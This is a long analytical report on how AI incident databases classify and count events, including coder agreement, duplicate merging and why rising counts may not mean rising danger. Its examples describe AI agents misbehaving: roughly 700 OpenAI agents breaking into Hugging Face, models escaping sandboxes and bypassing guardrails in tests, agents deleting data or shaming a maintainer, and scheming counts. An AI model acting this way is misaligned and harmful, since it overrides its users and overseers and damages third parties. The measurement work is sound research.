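4. The software stores each label with a short justification and a rating of confidence, which reflects whether the reports contained enough information.

The stored justifications help readers who doubt a label see why the model assigned it. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 percent of incidents.

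The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested newer models in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers independently coded ten incidents under five schemes: domain, subdomain, causal taxonomy, severity of harm, and the risk levels of the EU AI Act. The reviewers then agreed on a consensus coding, and the team compared eight models' classifications with it.

On severity, domain and causal labels, several models matched or exceeded the two reviewers' level of agreement with each other. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team then used Claude Opus 4.6 to review the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five schemes.

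This supports MIT's statement that the tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the evidence is weak. The sample had only ten incidents, so a single incident moved the score for domain by ten percentage points. The team also used those ten incidents to improve the instructions, then reported success on the same ten. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

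Agreement between the two human reviewers, the standard for judging models, was also low in places. On severity, their weighted kappa was 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A model can beat that score and still often disagree with experts.

The comparison also favoured the models because it set their agreement with the consensus against the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose two reviewers agree on seven incidents out of ten, and for the other three they adopt one reviewer's answer as the consensus. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on 8.5 incidents on average. A model that matches it on eight scores higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other, but lower than their average agreement with the consensus.

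### What agreement between coders establishes

The usual measure for categories is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement is important when one label dominates. In AIID's copy of the MIT labels, 958 of 988 incidents are "post-deployment". Two coders who assigned the timing labels at random in those proportions would agree about 94 percent of the time, but their kappa would be around zero. The MIT team reported uncorrected percentages for the causal taxonomy, which includes timing, so the models' success there may be partly due to timing being an easy field.

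Perfect agreement between coders may reflect a shared habit rather than clear categories. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an engineer at Meta independently gave the same labels to all 20 incidents they coded, for a kappa of 1. Yet the engineer considered four of the incidents ambiguous. In two of these, a chatbot had invented legal advice or citations, which could be classified by cause (the model's invention) or by consequence (legal liability). Both coders chose the consequence. The paper treats their agreement as strong evidence that its categories are unambiguous, but other coders might just as reasonably have chosen the cause.

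A model may also agree with people more than they agree with one another. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), human coders and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles. The average kappa was 0.56 between human coders and 0.69 between human coders and the model. For incidents involving chatbots, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. This could happen if the model tends to give the typical answer while each person departs from it in a different way. With at most six pairs of human coders per topic, the paper calls the comparison a sanity check and draws no firm conclusion.

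Some researchers run a model several times on each incident or use several models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) had a model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes random errors but not errors that the model makes every time. Consistency varies a lot between models. In MIT's test, Opus 4.6 repeated its own answer 94 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the cheaper Haiku 4.5.

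*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to label 6,639 incidents and treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence in the labels. It treated the labels for 342 incidents written up as news summaries as less reliable than those for security advisories, which describe flaws in technical terms. AIID consists mostly of news reports, so its incidents are probably harder for a model to label than security advisories are.

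Agreement between coders doesn't correct errors in the reports. Two careful coders who had only Hugging Face's first disclosure, which referred to an "attacker", might well have agreed on "intentional" and "malicious actors", and both would have been wrong. Still, if a model classifies reports much as experts do, that is enough to justify using it on thousands of records, provided that somebody recodes them when new facts emerge.

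### Faults that better coding won't fix

MIT's software must choose one domain per incident, even when two fit equally well. If it puts the Hugging Face break-in under system safety, anyone counting security incidents will miss it. MIT is considering a score for how relevant each domain is. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, already allows several domain labels per incident. Its two expert coders reached a kappa of 0.74, so allowing several labels doesn't necessarily prevent coders from agreeing. But the domains' shares then no longer add up to 100 percent, which also makes them easy to misread.

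Categories also become outdated as the technology changes. GMF's most common known goals are autonomous driving and face recognition, and its most common known technology is visual object detection. "Code generation", the closest match for a coding agent, appears once, as a potential goal. Sidhu and colleagues warn that categories based on one period's technology may later leave most incidents under "other", while constant revision makes years hard to compare. One CSET field records whether the AI was interacting with another AI. According to CSET's guidance, this "happens very rarely", but about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack.

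A new edition of a taxonomy can change what a count means. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy had a severity scale on which "severe" harm included people who "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", according to the AI Incident Database, so a chart of severe incidents under that edition would mix injuries and deaths with near misses. Labels can also change within an edition. An AI Incident Database page with older MIT counts lists 270 incidents in the system-safety domain, nine more than the newer page, although the total number of coded incidents grew. At least nine incidents must have been moved to another domain or removed from the dataset.

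Finally, most schemes cover only part of a database. In 2024, when AIID held more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Coders did not pick these incidents at random, so the share in each category may differ from the share in the whole database. Older incidents had more time to be labeled, which may help explain why GMF's labels include so many cars and so few chatbots. Before quoting a percentage, it helps to check how many incidents have labels and when labels were last added.

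### One scheme or several

The case for one shared scheme is that people could add and compare figures from different databases. CSET argued in 2023 that separate definitions and methods may produce incompatible data, and that analysts may not be able to tell why their results differ. Mylius told TIME that the lack of a comprehensive structure in AIID makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns".

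AIID has deliberately hosted several classification schemes since it published its first. McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the database offers no "canonical source of truth", because reasonable people have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. People also need different information. An engineer trying to prevent another Hugging Face attack needs to know how the agents reached the internet, while an insurer needs to know what the victims lost. Popchanovska and colleagues' taxonomy instead records how companies, courts and others reportedly responded to an incident.

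The AI Incident Database (AIID) tries to limit the clutter that having several schemes can create. Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for new taxonomies that don't substantially duplicate existing ones, have clear definitions and ideally map onto other major schemes. It also calls for categories that describe incidents without blaming anyone. MIT's entity field fits poorly with that rule, because choosing "AI" or "human" as the main cause comes close to assigning blame. The coder works from news reports, so the label may also depend on whether a story describes a "rogue AI" or a careless company.

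Language models have weakened the case for a single taxonomy. When people classified every incident by hand, each extra taxonomy took months of work, and changing one meant starting again. Mylius notes that software can apply a new taxonomy to old records, so databases that used different taxonomies can be compared. The software can't supply details that the incident reports never contained, such as the instructions OpenAI gave its agents.

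Every database should probably record a small set of facts in the same way, with separate taxonomies built on top. These facts could include who was harmed, which system was involved, whether it was in a test or in ordinary use, and what people had told it to do. Intent should be split into separate fields for the developer, the user and any outside attacker. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was both developer and user, so both of those fields would be "unintentional" and the attacker field would be "none". Evidence about the agents' own aims could go in a note.

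## Counting events without counting them twice

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists the break-in at Hugging Face as one incident, number 1604. The attack involved about 700 agents and more than 17,000 logged actions, so counting agents or actions instead would give hundreds or thousands of events.

### One attack or 17,600 actions

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted, when METR published its much higher figure, that early accounts of the break-in mentioned only one or two agents. Hugging Face's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describes "an autonomous AI agent" driven by a combination of OpenAI models. Both Hugging Face's description and METR's count are reasonable, because Hugging Face saw a single campaign arriving from many short-lived computing environments, while METR could tell the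 agents apart in OpenAI's transcripts.

| Unit | Count | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 1 | AIID |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | METR |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | METR |
| Clusters of attacker actions | About 6,280 | Hugging Face |
| Attacker actions | About 17,600 | Hugging Face |

The last figure is a minimum because it covers only the actions investigators could recover. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face referred to "tens of thousands" of automated actions but had only about 17,000 recorded events to analyse.

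The best unit to count depends on the question. An insurer would probably count one break-in. Someone estimating how readily agents join such an attack would need the number of agents that took part and the number that could have. According to the website Globaia, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. If the number was 20,000, 6 percent used the message board; if it was 90,000, only 1.3 percent did. The agents also shared discoveries and copied one another, so 700 agents in one coordinated attack are weaker evidence of a general tendency than 700 that each broke into something independently.

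The UK AI Security Institute's July incident can also be counted in more than one way. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 unsanctioned actions, which took place in 10 of 122 test runs. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 8 percent of runs, at an overall rate of about 16 per 100 runs. The AI Incident Database groups four reports, including the institute's own, into one record, Incident 1633.

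Sometimes two writers give the same number with different units. Mawson wrote that OpenAI had disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images, while Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), an Axios article, that the agents had leaked 53 images. Both can be right only if each case involved exactly one image.

### From reports to records

By March 2026 AIID held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to MIT tracker figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Counting reports as incidents would make the total about four times too high.

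Dividing by four would not reliably fix the mistake, because the ratio of reports to incidents changes. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of the database from October 2024 with 3,805 reports of 815 incidents, or 4.7 reports each. Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by 45 percent and the number of incidents by 68 percent. Newer incidents have had less time to attract coverage, which may explain part of the difference, and the two teams may have filtered the database differently.

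To merge reports, an editor has to recognise when different accounts describe the same event. Russo and colleagues give the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One headline reported that 54 workers were treated, and another that 24 were sent to hospital. Both numbers can be right, because not everyone who needed treatment went to hospital. But an editor who matched stories by the number of victims would have recorded two accidents.

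To build the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Software suggested possible duplicates when two candidates shared an identifier, a source or a quotation, had the same vendor and date, or had similar titles. A curator reviewed every suggested link and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Another 52 leads without a retrievable source went into quarantine and don't appear in any statistic.

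AIR's rules for merging and splitting are:

- Several reports of one event make one record.
- A campaign makes one record, however many malicious files or victims it involved.
- A security advisory that several parties coordinated can also be a single record.
- A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it make two records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about realised harm.

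Under the last rule, the EchoLeak demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot counts as one record. If criminals later used the same flaw to steal a company's email and a court filing documented the theft, AIR would add a second record. Another article about the original demonstration would not add one. Kumar and colleagues also publish which candidates went into which record, so readers who disagree with a merger can undo it.

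The OECD's automated monitor, AIM, has at least two entries for the attack on Hugging Face. One followed the first announcements in July. The other, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), is dated August and adds that the agents had coordinated for months. A third entry, about the takeover of a German wiki, also mentions the attack. A separate August entry is defensible because it also covers attacks on OpenAI's own systems, but anyone who counted attacks by adding up AIM's entries would count this one at least twice.

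Combining databases creates further duplicates. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* started with the 3,754 records in AIAAIC and AIID. The researchers retrieved 979 that might involve AI agents, then removed 29 duplicates and 255 that did not fit their criteria, leaving 695. Adding two databases' record counts therefore gives a poor estimate of how many events they cover, although here more records were removed as irrelevant than as duplicates.

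The overlap between two incident databases is a poor basis for estimating how many events both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations from this kind of overlap. They mark 100 fish, release them, catch another 100 and count the marked ones. If ten are marked, the estimated population is 100 × 100 / 10, or 1,000. The method assumes that the second catch is independent of the first. Incident databases draw on many of the same newspapers, so they tend to share the famous cases, which would make the estimate too low. An event that left no public trace cannot appear in either database. Kumar and colleagues rule out using their duplicates this way for similar reasons.

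### Large and small incidents

An incident number can cover one victim or thousands. Atherton lists 148 incident numbers that AIID added between May and July 2026. One of them covers an investment-scam network with 15,500 web domains, and another covers Discord's moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. By contrast, AIID gave separate numbers to two scams in Florida in which somebody used an AI-generated picture of a missing dog to demand money for a vet.

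Each of these decisions is defensible. The two dog owners lived in different cities and received separate demands, and nobody has identified a victim for each of the 15,500 domains. But the results are hard to compare. At least 15 of the 148 numbers concern Kosovo, mostly AI-generated political media, including separate entries for airport videos that supported the politician Albin Kurti and ones that opposed him. Atherton explains that this group came from a deliberate search through local coverage and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of frequency.

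The AI Incident Database has also done the reverse, grouping several overlapping operations under one incident number. Its roundup for June and July 2025 described this entry as a "cluster-level record". It covers an alleged state-directed scheme, going back to at least 2021, in which workers used AI tools, including some that altered their faces, to get remote jobs and send the wages home in violation of sanctions. Giving each operation its own number, as with the Kosovo videos, would have produced a much larger count from the same facts.

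Kumar and colleagues warn that events that each count as one record can affect different numbers of people. Databases could reduce the problem by listing the number of known victims, accounts or machines beside each record, although for many events nobody knows how many there were.

One event can also appear several times within a single chart. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), an online dashboard, counts an event once for each company involved, and separately counts each agent and technique. If it held only the Hugging Face attack (two OpenAI models) and the UK institute's incident (one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model), the chart of companies would total three and the chart of agents four, although there were two events. The dashboard states these rules, but a screenshot of one chart might not include them.

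### Matching reports by software

Russo and colleagues tested software that could help AIID's editors decide which incident a new report belongs to:

1. A small language model converts the title and description of each incident into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.
2. The model does the same for the new report.
3. The software measures the similarity between the report and each incident by the angle between their embeddings.
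4. It ranks the incidents, with the most similar first.

In a test on 475 reports, the model's top three suggestions included the right incident 98 percent of the time. With titles alone, the figure fell to 77 percent, and a standard keyword search of the full text reached 58 percent. When the researchers trained the model on growing batches of reports in chronological order, the top-three figure ranged from 88 to 95 percent. That is still accurate enough to save an editor from searching more than a thousand incidents by hand.

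The software's task was easier than an editor's, however, because every report in the test already belonged to an incident in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new one. If a report arrived about a third missing-dog scam, the first two would probably top the list, and an editor would still have to notice that the dog and the victim were different. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried their method in AIID's daily work.

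Accepting the top suggestion automatically is also risky. A wrong merge removes an event from the count and leaves its reports under another event's title, where few people would look for them. An unmerged duplicate inflates the count, but both copies remain visible, so someone may notice them later.

### Six totals for one subject

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's collection contains 44 agent incidents. The table compares that total with five other published totals.

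| Compiler and source | Total | Unit | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, from Mawson | 30 | Incidents | 2022 to October 2026 | Autonomous agents, including deletions, intrusions and interference with shutdown controls |
| METR, from The Decoder | 44 | Incidents | Running total after the Hugging Face attack | Agents from major developers that defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results |
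| AIID, from Atherton | 148 | New incident numbers | Added May to July 2026, though some events are years older | Alleged harm or near harm involving any AI system |
| AIR, from Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Registry records | Disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026 | Agent events, including demonstrations without harm |
| Loss of Control Observatory, from its own paper | 698 | Incidents found in posts on X | October 2025 to March 2026 | Scheming and behaviour that may precede it |
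| AI companies and researchers, from Mills | Tens of thousands | Episodes of model behaviour | "Recent months" before 26 September 2026 | Steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic |

These totals can all be correct, because an event that belongs in one often doesn't belong in another. A deepfake scam could enter AIID but none of the others. A researcher's harmless demonstration that an agent can leak email could enter AIR. An agent that ignores a programmer's instructions might appear only in the Observatory's count. Only the last total is likely to include an agent that tries and fails to leave its sandbox in a company's private test.

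Much of the gap between AIR's 487 and the Vienna database's 30 probably comes from scope. AIR's total includes 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, and without them it falls to 202. Limiting the count to generative systems in which the agent itself acted and a real party suffered harm leaves 81 records. Explaining the rest of the gap would require comparing the two lists record by record.

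The totals also overlap, so adding them would count some events twice. The Hugging Face attack is one record in AIID and may account for hundreds of the episodes Mills reported, depending on whether the companies count attacks or agents.

### The "tens of thousands" at Axios

Mills, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, which the headline called "security incidents". The article's examples include agents that bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites, created message boards or prompted themselves. Some of these would count as security incidents under any definition, but an agent can prompt itself without breaking into anything.

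The total includes incidents from both internal tests and real use, and both successful and failed attempts to get past guardrails. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which staff try to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. They vary in severity, and Mills compares them with OpenAI's recent disclosures, which included a breach of an Australian government website.

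The number of cases rises with the amount of testing, so it can't by itself show, as the article argues, that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knows. Mills says later in the article that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour can produce tens of thousands of cases.

The one percentage in the article comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of certain test runs. If a company ran a million such tests, the result would be:

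1,000,000 × 0.015 = 15,000 episodes

Two million tests of the same model would produce 30,000 recorded episodes, although the model would be no more dangerous than before.

But the 1.5 percent came from adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without leaving the sandbox, so it would be wrong to apply that rate to ordinary tests, let alone to customers' use. If only 20,000 of the million runs were of this kind and the model never tried to escape in the rest, the total would be 300. The calculation illustrates how a small percentage can become a large number and doesn't estimate how many escapes occurred.

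The rate is also much lower for more serious events. The security company Adaptive Security writes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions to find the cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic has described four cases of unauthorised access during tests. If the review covered all four, the rate is about one case per 35,000 sessions.

The Axios figure is still useful evidence that AI companies know of far more misbehaviour than public databases contain. OpenAI evidently took its findings seriously, since it told Axios that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. To judge the danger, outsiders would need separate counts for tests and real use, for attempts and successes, and for cases with a known victim. They would also need the number of runs behind each count.

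### What the registry's percentages measure

AIR is better documented than the Axios figure, but readers can misuse its percentages too. Of its 487 records, 184, or 38 percent, involve realised harm. That does not mean that 38 percent of agent failures hurt somebody. The share depends mostly on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
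| Attack or attempt seen in ordinary use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Vulnerability reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The first two kinds of event usually become news because they did harm. In the other two, researchers typically find a weakness before it harms anyone. If researchers reported another 100 vulnerabilities next month, none of them with a victim, the overall share would fall from 38 to 31 percent, even though agents would have harmed just as many people as before.

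Kumar and colleagues mainly analyse a subset of 336 records in which generative AI was involved and the agent itself acted. Harm actually occurred in only 24 percent of these. The subset leaves out two groups in which harm was very common: cases where a person acted on an AI's output (31 of 36) and cases involving physical systems that don't use generative AI (43 of 44).

The share of records in the subset that involve realised harm also depends on a few prolific publishers. The largest source, the security-research website embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31 percent. Without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40 percent, because only 14 of their 170 records involved realised harm.

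This dependence on sources makes the 24 percent less precise than it looks. A standard calculation, which treats every record as independent, gives a 95 percent interval of 20 to 29 percent. When Kumar and colleagues instead resampled whole websites, the interval widened to between 15 and 38 percent. Even the wider interval applies only to this collection, not to all AI agents in use.

The authors' commercial interest also matters, because a company that sells products for securing agents could benefit from a long list of failures. The paper lists their employer as the software company Anaconda, and Enkrypt AI hosts the registry. One curator made or settled the first labels, and a second person checked all of them but could see the curator's answers, so nobody has measured whether independent coders would agree. An independent corrections process was planned but not yet running in September.

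However, the paper includes an unusually frank account of what its figures can't support. Enkrypt AI also warns on the registry's website that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The paper's supporting files contain the data and code behind every figure, so others can check the calculations.

### Autonomy and harm

In AIR's main subset, harm occurred in 8 percent of records about assistants, 8 percent of those about agents that need approval for important steps, 24 percent of those about semi-autonomous agents and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous ones. The last share is almost seven times the first, and a reader might conclude that giving an agent more freedom makes it that much more likely to do harm.

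Most of the difference disappears when the records are split by how they became public:

| Autonomy | All records with harm | Harm in observed attacks and failures | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

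At every level of autonomy, most records of observed attacks and failures involve harm, while almost no records of disclosures and demonstrations do. The overall share of records involving harm differs between levels because the mix of these two kinds of record differs. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 92 percent of the records about assistants but only 44 percent of those about fully autonomous agents.

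Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types. The results were 42 percent for assistants, 41 percent for agents that need approval, 34 percent for semi-autonomous agents and 45 percent for fully autonomous ones. The shares are now similar across levels, and semi-autonomous agents have the lowest. This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either, because some of the groups are tiny. Even the full catalogue has only three observed attacks or failures among agents that need approval.

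The autonomy labels are a further complication because coders assign them according to what the agent did in the event, not what the product can do. They labelled EchoLeak "assistant" because Copilot fetched the malicious email while helping a user with something else. They labelled the Replit deletion "semi-autonomous", and Remoteli, a bot that chose and published posts without anyone approving them, "fully autonomous". The same product could receive different labels in different events. If an agent's most independent actions are also the ones that do damage, harmful events will tend to get higher autonomy labels, whatever the product's usual level of autonomy.

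To find out whether autonomy causes harm, researchers would need to know how often people use each kind of agent without incident. They could also give similar agents the same tasks and permissions, require human approval for some of them, and compare how often each group does damage. AIR has neither kind of data.

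## Judging whether a rising count means rising danger

Suppose a database records 20 harmful deletions by coding agents in one year and 100 in the next. The agents may have become more dangerous, more people may have used them, or victims may have become more likely to report deletions.

### Three factors in every count

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm is recorded

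In symbols, N = E × h × p, where h is the base rate. For the coding agents, E could be the number of sessions with permission to delete files, and p is the share of harmful deletions that pass all five filters and enter the database. The equation is exact only if the database contains no duplicates or false reports, because these would add to N.

The table gives one set of invented figures that would produce the rise from 20 to 100.

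| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions (E) | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | × 5 |
| Harmful deletions per 1,000 sessions (h) | 1 | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful deletions (E × h) | 1,000 | 2,500 | × 2.5 |
| Chance that a deletion is recorded (p) | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents (N) | 20 | 100 | × 5 |

Here the count rises fivefold while each session becomes half as likely to end in a harmful deletion, but total harm still grows 2.5 times. A programmer deciding whether to use an agent needs the rate of harm per session, and a government planning for the damage needs the total, but neither can work out their figure from the count alone.

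The chance that an incident is recorded can change quickly, for example when a company starts searching its old logs. In September, Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* that what had been "one-off stories" a few months earlier now felt "like a flood". Parekh was responding to the Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. That total is evidence that companies were looking harder, but without a comparable figure for an earlier period, it is not evidence that agents were misbehaving more often.

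### Nearly 700 cases from X

The best-known claim of a rising trend comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who reported a 4.9-fold rise in "scheming-related" incidents in posts on X. The posts cover five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers collected and filtered them in four steps:

1. Software searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. It used more than 1,000 search terms and found 3,391,950 posts.
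2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep borderline ones. That left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. After the removal of tests and experiments, 895 posts had scored at least 5.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

To score 5, a post needs a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows something that looks like misalignment or concealment, and an innocent explanation must be less plausible. The evidence can still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. The model's instructions are to pick the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error when it cannot tell an error from scheming. On 52 test posts selected by the researchers, Opus 4.6 agreed fairly well with the consensus of two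 human reviewers (weighted kappa of 0.77).

An incident can qualify by showing either misalignment or concealment, whereas scheming requires both, so an agent that openly deletes the wrong folder can be counted. The total also depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182 and a threshold of 7 only 30. In the only incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, after he rejected its code.

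Merging duplicates was important because 112 of the 895 posts concerned one event, in which an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw deleted a user's emails. But the researchers also split some groups that their software had merged, and they seem to have gone too far when they turned five posts about Replit into five incidents. By their own descriptions, two of the posts were about the same deleted database, two were about the same erased codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several companies' agents. The database deletion, which happened during a code freeze, also looks like the one from July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect the total, but the chart dates incidents by when people posted about them, which may be months after they happened.

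### What the 4.9-fold rise can support

The researchers compared the study's first 32 days with its last 32. They also counted two broader kinds of post to check whether people were simply talking more about AI.

| Posts or incidents on X | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
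| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

The number of incidents grew almost three times as fast as the number of posts discussing scheming, so more discussion cannot explain all of the increase. Statistical tests also make chance a very unlikely explanation. A regression on the daily counts estimated that incidents grew by about 47 percent a month. When the researchers controlled for the volume of both kinds of post, the estimate fell to roughly 27 percent a month.

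This is a good check on one reason p might rise, but there are others. Users may have become more willing to take screenshots, for example, or may have learned which behaviour interests safety researchers. The check also does not measure exposure. If the use of agents with access to people's files tripled during the study, and the chance of recording rose 1.7-fold along with the discussion, the count would rise 5.1-fold (3 × 1.7) even if agents were no more likely to misbehave. Nobody has shown that use tripled, but it must have grown, because OpenClaw came out only in November 2025 and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released more capable agents during the study.

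Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the rise "could suggest an increasing propensity to scheme" but could also result from more agents, heavier use or changes in reporting. To estimate propensity, they would need to know how many times a model could have schemed and did not. They list several other limits:

- X users are disproportionately technology professionals, and many developers cannot share transcripts from work.
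- Some screenshots may be fake, or the user may have misunderstood what happened.
- An agent that seems to pursue its own goal may just be bad at following instructions. This could explain the most serious cases, including the deleted databases.
- Some cases rest mainly on a model's written reasoning, which can be misleading.

Elsewhere the paper is less careful. It says that "scheming-related incidents are increasing sharply", when the evidence is about posts that describe such incidents.

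*Lessons from a Chimp* and other earlier critiques of scheming research objected to anecdotes and to tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that their cases come from ordinary use, where no experimenter set up the situation and the model had no test to detect. This is a strong answer to doubts that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but a weaker one to the objection about anecdotes. The collection of 698 screenshots is large and carefully sorted, but without a measure of exposure they are still anecdotes. The researchers suggest using the cases to form hypotheses for experiments, which seems a better use than measuring a trend.

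### From 158 in June to 306 in July

The Loss of Control Observatory has continued the count. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The increase from June to July looks less dramatic beside the earlier study, which found 10 incidents a day in its last 32 days, ending in March. The count was about 5 a day in June and about 10 in July. If the Observatory's method stayed the same, the count fell by half in the spring and then returned to its previous level. Neither change is good evidence that the danger from agents changed by the same proportion.

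Late July was also an unusual time for news about agents. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July. By 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, had published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which discusses three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models.

This news could have raised the count in two ways. First, people posted about the story itself. The search terms in the original study include "Hugging Face", "rogue", "escape" and "sandbox", so the software would have collected many of these posts. The later steps should remove most of them, because they merge duplicates and exclude tests, but the researchers describe their detection of tests as imperfect. Second, the news may have made users more likely to post about their own cases. A programmer whose agent ignored an instruction might have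 said nothing about it in June but posted a screenshot in late July, when rogue agents were in the news. This second effect is harder to remove, because each of those posts would describe a real, separate event.

Daily figures would help show whether news coverage caused the rise, since news that broke on 16 July cannot explain a rise that began on 1 July. The published totals provide only a hint. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives an average of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August, or about 339 in all, which is 33 more than in July. Since the two periods overlap from 9 to 31 July, the first week of August must have had about 33 more incidents than the first eight days of July. The news may have encouraged people to post, but steady growth in the use of agents would produce the same pattern.

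InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the Observatory's warning that its statistics depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, adds that software developers posted most of the year's cases and that the Observatory thinks its figures probably understate the problem. They probably do, but a count that is too low every month can still exaggerate growth. If the number of cases stayed the same but users posted 1 percent of them in June and 2 percent in July, the Observatory would report a doubling while missing at least 98 percent of cases in both months.

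The Observatory also found that a growing proportion of incidents involved more severe deception or conflict with users' intentions. A proportion is less sensitive than a total to the number of people posting, but it could still rise if users stopped posting milder cases after weeks of dramatic stories.

### How the headlines changed the claim

In its coverage of the first study, the US news site Common Dreams reported that AI systems were disobeying commands "nearly five times as often as they did in October". "As often" implies a rate, which the study could not measure. It would have been accurate to say that researchers found nearly five times as many credible examples on X.

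Coverage of the July figure varied more. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) referred to "reported incidents" and included the caveat about X. The same Pakistani newspaper's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), published that day, described the July cases alongside OpenAI's 700 agents and the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Readers could easily assume that the 300 cases were of that kind, although the Observatory's original method excludes tests. The article also includes an example more typical of what users post, in which an OpenClaw agent removed someone from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a morning class.

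Other outlets attributed the claim to the wrong body. The Independent Uganda's *Number of AI agents going out of control peaks in July* (2026), which carried a report from the Russian news agency TASS, attributed the study to the UK institute and put the July figure at more than 330. The institute funds the Observatory but does not run it, and the higher number may refer to the 30 days to 7 August. PhoneArena, a technology site, wrote that UK regulators were calling for emergency measures. The call came from the Observatory, which belongs to a think tank, so readers may have mistaken a researcher's proposal for an official finding.

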